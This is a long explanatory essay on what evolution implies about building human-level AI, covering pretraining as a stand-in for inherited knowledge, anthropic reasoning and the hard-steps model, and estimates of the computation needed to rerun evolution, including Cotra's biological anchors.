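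Pretraining has no genomic bottleneck, so it doesn't need to separate methods from facts. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, about 180 times as much as the human genome. Developers can copy all of it into every new system. A new system can therefore start with far more information than a child inherits, so the small capacity of our genome is weak evidence about what an AI system needs at the start.

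Some practical evidence suggests that text can provide a useful starting point. In the mid-2010s Karpathy worked on an OpenAI project that tried to train software to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for success. Without pretraining, the software succeeded too rarely to learn much. Developers now train such systems on top of language models, and Karpathy says they are much more competent. Pretraining on text makes a learner's first attempts good enough to improve on, which is at least one of the things evolution does for animals.

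Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects this use of text. He argues in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* that models trained on text learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, they can't have real prior knowledge because they have no goal by which to judge whether an action was right. He thinks machines should learn from the consequences of their own actions, as animals do. He calls language "a small veneer on the surface" and believes that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

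Patel answered that language models trained further with reinforcement learning had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton considers mathematics a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a mathematical step, whereas those of a physical action have to be learned from experience. This reasonably limits what the Olympiad result shows, but the result is still hard to reconcile with his broader claim that text provides no useful prior, since those models started from text and then learned to pursue a goal.

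Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, focuses more on how efficiently people learn. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he grants that evolution may have equipped us well for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, perhaps because the hardest parts, such as recognising a car, rely on abilities our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He infers that people have a better method of learning than current models do.

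New skills can reuse old abilities, which weakens the inference. Chimpanzees can compare quantities, and programming draws on language, planning and an understanding of cause and effect, all of which are much older than computers. Mathematics students also benefit from textbooks and teaching methods improved over generations. Sutskever's examples are good evidence against an inherited module for algebra, but they don't rule out an inherited understanding of space, objects and causes that makes algebra easier to learn. If people do have a better learning method, evolution would have produced that too.

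Still, models train on far more language than people hear. According to Patel, Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, so the model received around 100,000 times as much language. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but understands what they know more deeply. Better mathematics scores from models wouldn't settle whether he is right, because his claim is about how much practice a learner needs to reach a given level.

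Sutskever also suspects that emotions matter. He describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Emotions may give people a sense of whether they are doing well long before the outcome is clear. Sutskever thinks a model might learn an equivalent from the many descriptions of people's feelings and choices in text, though he isn't sure.

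Text is a much poorer substitute for inherited motor skills. People write down what they did and why, but hardly ever which muscles they tightened and by how much. Developers have to get that information from other sources, such as simulations or recordings of robots.

Text seems able to supply much of the knowledge and some of the methods that inherited brain structure helps people acquire. It is less certain that text can also make a machine learn as efficiently as a person. Comparing all of pretraining with a childhood doesn't answer this, because if pretraining substitutes for evolution, most of its data corresponds to our ancestors' experience rather than a child's. It would be fairer to give a pretrained model and a person the same unfamiliar skill to learn and compare how much practice each needs.

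## What the timing of evolution says about improbable steps

The inherited difference between human and ape brains may be small, but evolution may still have needed extraordinary luck to produce it. If so, evolution's success would give engineers little reason to expect that they can repeat it. The dates of major events in the history of life give some evidence about how much luck evolution needed, but they are hard to interpret because any observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was.

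### Why our existence is not enough

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist, and small improvements lead from the first nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces it.

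Evolution's success on Earth does not obviously favour either hypothesis, because of the observation selection effect. Similarly, interviewing only lottery winners cannot show whether the odds of winning were one in ten or one in ten million, because all of them won.

If Hard Intelligence is true, engineers who tried to create AI by rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate an enormous number of planets to expect intelligence to evolve on even one.

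### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether existing as an observer is evidence of anything. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with an imaginary case. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if tails, a thousand, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people, you know the procedure, and your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

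Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as someone picked at random from your reference class, meaning the set of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 1% of people are. So:

chance of heads = (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%

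The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely. Seeing a low number favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the chance of heads is 50%.

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, our existence does not change the probabilities of Hard and Non-hard Intelligence under SSA, because every member of the class lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Under SIA, our existence multiplies the odds of Non-hard over Hard Intelligence by 10<sup>1000</sup>, because Non-hard Intelligence implies 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us.

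SIA seems to favour intermediate difficulty, where intelligence evolves fairly reliably but usually takes billions of years, over the easiest possible evolution. We live on a planet 4.5 billion years old and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few observers would see what we see, and colonists from elsewhere might have taken the Earth before we appeared.

Many people find SIA objectionable because it lets someone settle factual questions with almost no evidence. Suppose that everything biologists had learned made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence. Someone who followed SIA should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that Hard Intelligence is false. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that they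 exist.

One problem with SSA is that its answers depend on the reference class, which the rule doesn't specify. If your class contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, your room number is no evidence about the coin, and the chance of heads stays at 50%. Another problem is that SSA supports the Doomsday Argument, which uses birth order instead of room numbers. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far. If there will only ever be 200 billion, half of all people are born this early, but if there will be 200 trillion, only 0.05% are. SSA therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. Several philosophers developed SIA as a reply to this argument, because it cancels the effect.

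Shulman and Bostrom do not choose between the rules. For people who accept SIA, the argument from evolution to the feasibility of AI is already strong. The dates matter more to people who accept SSA, so the rest of this section assumes SSA.

### Carter's argument from our late arrival

The Earth has been able to support life for roughly 4.4 billion years. The oceans will probably evaporate in a little over a billion more as the Sun brightens, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the available time. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that our late arrival is a sign that intelligent life is very improbable.

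Nobody can calculate how long a planet like ours typically needs to produce intelligent observers, so Carter considered three possibilities. If the typical time were much shorter than the life of the planet, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If the two were about the same, the pace of evolution would match the lifespan of a star, though nothing obvious connects them. If the typical time were much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the rare exceptions would have to do so within the planet's lifetime. Carter thought the last possibility was the most plausible.

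Carter's conclusion depends on how wide a range of times one considers plausible at the start. He thought a typical time of a few billion years was unlikely because it is a narrow band in a range spanning many orders of magnitude. Someone who already expected large evolutionary changes to take hundreds of millions of years would find the match much less surprising. Snyder-Beattie (2020) argues that rejecting the conclusion that intelligent life is rare would require exceptionally conservative starting assumptions, evidence that the main transitions happened much earlier or more than once, or another explanation of why they took so long.

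### How many hard steps

Carter supposed that intelligence requires a series of evolutionary changes in a fixed order, and that some of them are hard steps, meaning that their expected waiting time is longer than the period in which a planet can support life. In the simplest model, each step has a constant chance per year of happening once the previous step is complete.

If a step's expected wait is *T*, its chance of happening within a much shorter time *t* is about *t* ÷ *T*. A step with an expected wait of 100 billion years thus has about a 4% chance of happening within 4.4 billion. For *n* hard steps:

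chance of finishing by time *t* ≈ *t*<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ (*n*! × *T*<sub>1</sub> × *T*<sub>2</sub> × … × *T*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The factor *n*! appears because *n* steps can happen in *n*! orders and only one order is right. If two steps each have an expected wait of 100 billion years, the chance of completing both in the right order within 4.4 billion years is 0.044<sup>2</sup> ÷ 2, or about 0.1%.

Among planets that finish all *n* hard steps before some deadline *W*, the share that finish by an earlier time *t* is (*t* ÷ *W*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This share is the chance of finishing by *t* divided by the chance of finishing by *W*, and the expected waits appear in both, so they cancel out. The date of our arrival is therefore evidence about how many hard steps there were, but not about how hard they were.

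If the Earth's habitable period is 5.5 billion years and there were seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least as early as ours is (4.4 ÷ 5.5)<sup>7</sup>, or 21%. The economist Robin Hanson obtained this figure in 1998. With five steps the share is 33%, with 20 it is about 1%, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion.

Shulman and Bostrom describe this as evidence for fewer than eight hard steps. That is too strong, because an outcome with a 21% chance is quite ordinary. But the model makes dozens of hard steps implausible. If evolution had depended on luck at every stage of the last few billion years, we would have arrived much closer to the deadline.

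The time left over also suggests a best guess for the number of steps. On average, successful planets have *W* ÷ (*n* + 1) remaining when they finish. Four steps fit well, since 5.5 ÷ (4 + 1) is 1.1 billion years. Watson (2008) also estimated about four. Mills, Macalady and colleagues recount in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) that Carter assumed the Earth would stay habitable for most of the Sun's life of about 10 billion years, and proposed only one or two steps.

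### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

It's natural to assume that the hardest steps took longest. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, uses five locks to show why this is wrong. Someone has one hour to open all of them, in order, by random guessing. The easiest lock has one dial with ten numbers and the hardest has five, so the expected times run from 36 seconds to 100 hours. By my calculation, only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Hanson gives the average times for the successful attempts, converted here to minutes:

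| Lock | Expected time | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 dials | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 dials | 60 | 12 |
| 4 dials | 600 | 14 |
| 5 dials | 6,000 | 14 |
| Time left at the end | – | 14 |

In successful attempts, the easy locks take about as long as usual, but the two hardest take equally long even though one is ten times harder than the other. A very hard lock opens within the hour only by luck, and if it takes most of the hour, too little time is left for the other locks. Even if the last lock had an expected time of a million years, it would take about a quarter of an hour on average in successful attempts.

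The same reasoning applies to a common argument about the origin of life. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes a 2002 argument that the faster life appeared on Earth, the more probable it is elsewhere. Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) had already argued that life could have appeared early here and still be very improbable, since planets where it appeared too late would have had no time left for observers to evolve.

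According to Overcoming Bias' *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous extended the even-spacing result from steps with a constant chance per year to steps whose chance rises steadily from zero, and to histories in which evolution could have taken many branching paths.

The steps are evenly spaced only on average. They behave like moments picked at random from the available time and put in order, so any actual set of gaps between them varies a good deal. In Hanson's example, the standard deviation of the gaps is at least 76% of their average.

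Mills and colleagues collected the hard steps that earlier writers had proposed, most often the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells (complex cells with a nucleus), animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these steps average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. If Hanson's 76% applied here, the standard deviation would be at least 0.6 billion. The steps are therefore more evenly spaced than the model predicts, though with so few gaps this could be chance. Some writers also chose candidates partly for their even spacing, so the pattern isn't independent support for the model.

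### Hard steps in the history of brains

If the arrival of humans was the last of five hard steps, the other four fall at random in the model over the preceding 4.4 billion years. Each has a 92.7% chance (1 − 0.32 ÷ 4.4) of having happened before amniotes appeared about 320 million years ago. The chance that all four did is about 74% (0.927<sup>4</sup>). The chance that any of them happened in the six million years since our split from chimpanzees is about 0.5% (4 × 6 ÷ 4,400).

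The table gives the chance that at least one hard step other than the last fell within each period:

| Period | 3 steps in total | 5 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the chimpanzee split (6 million years) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Since the end-Cretaceous extinction (66 million) | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Since the first amniotes (320 million) | 14% | 26% | 41% |
| Since early vertebrates (500 million) | 21% | 38% | 57% |

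Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. This is evidence against a pessimistic view of AI on which human thought required a long series of improbable accidents within a few million years. Engineers would be very unlikely to reproduce twenty such accidents by luck, but they might reproduce one, especially if they understood its effect.

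But these calculations do not cover the last step, which may have been human cognition. Carter's two candidates for improbable steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If he was right about the second, its expected wait could have been ten billion years or ten trillion, and our arrival date would look much the same.

The timing provides some evidence against a hard final step. Several groups of mammals evolved larger brains in the Eocene. If human intelligence became possible only then, around 50 million years ago, it took at most 50 million years to evolve. In the five-step model, where gaps average nearly 900 million years, the chance of a wait that short is about 5%. A step that normally takes tens of millions of years would explain the date better. But this inference depends on the starting date. If animals with a suitable nervous system had existed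 for 300 million years before human intelligence evolved, the wait was not unusually short.

Both mammals and birds have evolved larger brains relative to their bodies since the dinosaurs died out. A hard step is very unlikely to happen twice, so Hanson suggested that if large brains required one, it probably happened in the common ancestor of birds and mammals, at least 300 million years ago. He also suggested that the last hard step might have given mammals, but not birds, a potential for language that went unused until brains grew large enough.

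Crows and octopuses evolved their intelligence separately, which makes hard steps unlikely between simple nervous systems and animals like these. The timing evidence suggests there was at most about one hard step between those animals and humans. Together, this evidence leaves far fewer points where evolution could have needed extraordinary luck, though the final step to human abilities may still have been very lucky.

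### How long the Earth will stay habitable

All estimates of the number of hard steps depend on when Earth will stop being able to support complex life. Most researchers have expected land plants to die out in about a billion years. As the Sun brightens, rocks should weather faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air, until too little is left for plants to grow. Animals that depend on plants would die out too.

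Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, drew on recent data suggesting that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier models assumed. In their model, the decline in carbon dioxide can then slow and even temporarily reverse, so plants eventually die from heat rather than from too little carbon dioxide. That could happen 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now.

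This longer future suggests fewer hard steps. With 1.86 billion years remaining, the chance that we would arrive as early as we did if there were seven steps falls from 21% to about 8%. The number of steps that best fits the remaining time falls from four to between two and three. With fewer steps, it is less likely that any of the earlier ones took place while brains were evolving.

The new estimate is far from settled. Plants lasted another 0.5 to 1.86 billion years across the settings that Graham and colleagues tried. The longer figures also assume that plants can survive at 65°C. That limit is based on a grass that tolerates such heat around its roots with the help of a fungus, which must carry a particular virus. A planet can also lose its large animals for reasons other than the brightening of its star, so even a correct date for the last plants might not be the right deadline.

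### Environmental gates

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, each major change was reasonably likely once the environment permitted it, and evolution took so long because the environment changed slowly. Carter considered this kind of explanation hard to imagine.

Oxygen is their main example. The early atmosphere contained almost none, and more than trace amounts persisted only after about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Eukaryotic cells probably needed some oxygen to evolve, in which case they could not have appeared in the first half of Earth's history. The highest-altitude permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. Open fires, and therefore any industry based on burning fuel, need about 88%.

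Supporters of hard steps reply that some changes happened only once, which suggests that they were improbable. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations for why a change might appear to have happened only once. The first species to make the change may occupy the available niche and prevent others from following, or the change may have happened several times, with all but one lineage dying out and leaving no recognisable trace.

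They illustrate the second explanation with *Paulinella*, an amoeba that took in photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done something similar. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If these had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would probably have concluded that such an event happened only once. Human intelligence might be similar, since other hominins may have had comparable abilities before they died out.

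Replying in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that any single change might have waited for the right environment. But he thinks this explanation makes it a coincidence that the gaps between the major changes are roughly equal, and another that the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable is similar to those gaps. He adds that the universe looks empty, so if intelligence evolves readily, something else must make visible, expanding civilisations rare.

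The coincidences are less striking than he suggests. Whether the gaps are equal depends on which changes one counts, and if Graham and colleagues are right, the remaining time is about twice the average gap. His point about the universe also holds only if some civilisations would expand and we would notice. Mills and colleagues say that most researchers who search for alien signals are not puzzled by the silence, because they have examined so little of the sky.

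Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and both accounts could be partly right. Hanson notes that Carter's model can apply to the time left after subtracting environmental delays. If the window for human life opened 400 million years ago, when oxygen reached the necessary level, and will close in 1.1 billion years, then we arrived 27% of the way through it. If one hard step remained when the window opened, the chance of arriving at least this early is 27%. With two it is about 7%, and with three about 2%.

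The environmental account could therefore explain why animals with complex brains took billions of years to appear, but the later step to humans could still have been difficult. Oxygen levels can't explain why nearly 400 million years passed between the opening of this window and the first humans. Mills and colleagues propose testing their account by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on other planets, which would show whether the earlier changes are common but would reveal little about the step from ape to human.

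### Disasters and dead ends

Carter's model assumes that a completed step is permanent. But an asteroid or an ice age can wipe out every species that has a new ability, and evolution then has to start again from an earlier stage. If the chance of such a loss is 20% every 100 million years, an ability has only an 11% chance of lasting a billion years. Planets where evolution completes every step will therefore tend to be ones where the later steps followed quickly.

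Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added losses of this kind to the model. They found that hard steps can then happen rapidly or in clusters, so earlier estimates may have missed some. If disasters affect complex life more than simple life, the steps also come faster towards the present. They suggest that the growth in biological complexity over the last 500 million years may include unrecognised hard steps.

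That period contains almost the whole history of vertebrate brains, so the percentages in the table above could be too low. Shulman and Bostrom had considered the same objection and thought its effect was modest. Longer gaps between steps expose a planet to more risk of disaster, but they also give the steps more time to happen, and at plausible rates of disaster the extra time offsets much of the risk. Even so, the 0.5% figure for the period since the chimpanzee split depends on the assumption that steps last once they happen.

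Dead ends are a more serious problem for the argument about AI, because they may be undetectable from the dates. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on nearly every planet with animals, but only one design in a million can develop into a human-level brain. Suppose also that whichever design appears first spreads everywhere and leaves no niche for a better one. Almost every planet would then never evolve human-level intelligence, but the few with the right design would do so on an ordinary schedule. Their inhabitants would see no suspicious delay in their evolutionary history, even though their planet had been extremely lucky.

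The separate evolution of clever animals does not rule this out, because octopuses, crows and humans all descend from an ancestor that already had neurons. AI researchers could also reach a dead end if a successful design attracted most of the money and talent but could not be extended to human level. They could escape more easily than evolution, since they can return to an abandoned idea or start a new one while the dominant design is still in use.

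## The computation needed to repeat evolution

If evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, engineers might produce human-level AI without understanding intelligence. They could write a program that keeps a population of simulated brains, tests them, and copies the best ones with random changes until one reaches human level. Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms. The argument assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to search as much as natural selection did.

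### Counting neurons

Making a random change to a design takes almost no computation, but testing the result takes a lot, because a simulated brain has to develop and learn before anyone can see how well it works. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed that each of the world's 10<sup>19</sup> insects has 10<sup>5</sup> neurons, as many as a fruit fly, although most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied the total by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect this number, since before farming they had fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons in total.

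The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

- A model that treats groups of neurons as units needs about 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron.
- A very simple model of a single neuron needs about 1,000.
- A Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, needs 1.2 million.
- A model that divides each neuron into many compartments needs roughly 1 to 12 billion.

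Finally, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the computer has to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than life:

speed needed = number of neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10<sup>9</sup>

The published estimate ranges from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS, but only the upper end follows from the inputs. At 1 FLOPS per neuron, the formula gives 10<sup>25</sup> × 1 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS, a thousand times the published lower end. Getting 10<sup>31</sup> would require simulating each neuron with only one operation about every 17 minutes.

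The corrected figure of 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS better fits their conclusion that a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, would not close the gap. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and they assumed tenfold growth every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would very nearly reach 10<sup>31</sup> FLOPS in a century but would take about 120 years to reach 10<sup>34</sup>.

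Even 10<sup>34</sup> is optimistic. If simulating a neuron took only 1 FLOPS, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need less computing power than a phone has. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) recounts two well-known estimates that are much higher. Moravec put the brain at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPS, based on what the retina computes, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil put it at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. All these figures are uncertain because nobody knows which events inside a neuron matter for thinking.

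### Cotra's estimates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a long report on when "transformative" AI would become affordable to train. By this she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her estimates counts all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

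10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOPS per animal = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. The best-studied species has 302 neurons, so Cotra's estimate works out to about 33 FLOPS per neuron.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds, so they must be multiplied by the 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds in a year to compare them with Cotra's. Their corrected lower end is then 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, which almost matches hers. The agreement is partly accidental, because she assumed far fewer neurons and more computation for each. If every neuron in Shulman and Bostrom's count needed as much computation as one in a human brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS, the total would be about 4 × 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP. This is probably too high for insects, whose neurons have fewer synapses, but it shows how uncertain the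 estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> is.

A human lifetime involves far less computation than evolution. Cotra counted the years from birth to age 32, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS this comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Her own lifetime figure is higher. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives it as 10<sup>27</sup> and explains that she multiplied her estimates by between 10 and 1,000 because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. According to Epoch AI, she chose a median of about 10<sup>28</sup>, partly because a lower figure would have implied that training runs the size of AlphaStar's had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI. AlphaStar was a 2019 program that played the video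 game *StarCraft II*.

Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes. Three of them ask how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does as much processing as a brain for each second of experience. They differ in how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. A fourth assumes a search like evolution's, but with a more efficient method and only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

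| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Neural network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| All of the above are far too low | – | 10% |

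*Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Comparison with today's training

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training a single model was about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The largest models of 2026 have probably used more. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the computation that a human brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS would perform in a lifetime, but only a twentieth of Cotra's adjusted lifetime figure.

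Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, used about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which matched a human lifetime's computation, but it was far from human level. Developers evidently needed better methods, more computation or both.

Evolution's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, roughly their recent rate, they would reach 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in about 20 years (log<sub>5</sub> of 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> is 20.5).

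That growth almost certainly can't last. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so computation would become about 300 times cheaper over those 20 years. Spending would have to rise about 700-billion-fold to provide the rest of the growth. Even if Grok 4 had cost only $100 million to train, the final training run would cost more than half a million times what the world economy now produces in a year.

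Cotra allowed for better algorithms to cut the computation needed by a factor of up to 100,000. Even so, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that her evolution estimate does not give a 50% chance of affordable transformative AI until around 2090.

### Why the figure may be too high

Natural selection was a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, and Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Evolution also has no way to use the outcome of one mutation to predict the outcome of another with similar effects. A programmer can avoid these inefficiencies. A programmer may also be able to judge a design from a short test, which would take much less computation than simulating its brain for a lifetime.

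Modern training also gets more information from each trial than evolution does. An animal's survival and number of offspring give little information about which of its genes helped. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights at once. In a network with a million weights, finding these effects by trial and error would require changing one weight at a time and running the network a million times. The standard method calculates all of them with about as much computation as three runs.

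How much computation gradient descent saves depends on the task. It works best when a measure of error changes smoothly with the weights, as in next-word prediction. It is much harder to use when the only feedback is whether an animal left offspring years later. It also adjusts the weights of a given design but doesn't usually invent the design. Ahuja and Schmidt note Jennifer Lin's objection that repeating evolution would also require a range of possible designs as broad as the one evolution explored. AI researchers now do much of the search for designs themselves, and the 10<sup>41</sup> figure doesn't measure how much computation their work replaces.

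Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to lower the estimate by calculating how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered. They propose an upper limit of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP if living things used this energy as efficiently as the human body does, or 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> at the brain's efficiency. These limits seem much lower than the method should give. About 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and a brain that gets 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS from 20 watts performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, this gives nearly 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. Getting a limit near 10<sup>40</sup> would require counting only a tiny fraction of the sunlight, such as the part that ends up as food for animals.

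### Why it may be too low

Cotra's calculation covers animals' brains but not their environment, which a programmer would also have to simulate. If this took as much computation as the brains, it would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that much computation would provide about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOPS for each plot ten metres square, about as much as a modest graphics card. This would be enough for detailed scenery and simple physics, but dividing the same budget among the 10<sup>21</sup> animals would leave only 10<sup>4</sup> FLOPS for each one's surroundings.

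*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for a far larger figure. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a better heart can matter as much as a better brain, and the post argues that an estimate shouldn't count only neurons. It counts every atom in living things and their surroundings, at one operation per atom per second. The post gives a total of 10<sup>70</sup> FLOP, but its inputs multiply to 10<sup>60</sup>, the figure Ahuja and Schmidt list for it.

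Either number would put the project permanently out of reach, but an engineer looking for intelligence doesn't need to evolve unrelated traits such as hearts. Shulman and Bostrom think the closest imitation of nature is unlikely to be the best environment for evolving intelligence. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly. They also consider giving the evolving programs robot bodies in the real world, which would avoid the computation needed to simulate one. But robots can't operate faster than real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

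Speed limits simulations too, because each generation has to finish before the next can start. If a simulation advances in steps of a millisecond, a billion years takes about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps. Today's fastest processors run at around five billion cycles per second, so even at one cycle per step the simulation would take about 200 years, no matter how many processors ran in parallel. To finish sooner, engineers would have to shorten the simulated lives or simulate fewer generations.

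The estimate also assumes that one run of Earth's history is enough. If most planets like ours never produce intelligence, a typical rerun would fail. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked at Epoch AI, suggested that allowing for this could multiply the requirement by up to a million, to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP.

The amount of computation that could be saved is at least as uncertain as the extra computation that might be needed. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies could, for all we know, save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 10 orders of magnitude would reduce 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>31</sup>, about 20,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Saving 25 would reduce it to 10<sup>16</sup>, which a laptop can do in hours. The argument from evolutionary algorithms could therefore succeed easily or fail completely,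 depending on the size of the saving, which nobody has been able to estimate.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks such figures are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI becomes possible once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how either uses it.

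On his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available computing power. His main example is Moravec's 1988 forecast. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach his estimate for the brain, 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, by about 2010, and expected this to lead to human-level AI. The computers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

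The objection is strong against using 10<sup>41</sup> as a central estimate but weaker against using it as an upper limit, since a method that certainly works limits how much computation better methods should need. Ahuja and Schmidt describe the evolution figure as a "soft upper bound" in this sense. In Yudkowsky's essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy makes a similar reply, asking how an estimate can be both uninformative and predictably too high. Yudkowsky's character admits that there is "some justice" in this. But nobody knows whether a simulation using 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would produce intelligence, so the limit itself is uncertain. Even if the simulation would work, a limit 14 orders of magnitude above the computation used in current training rules out almost no plausible date for human-level AI.

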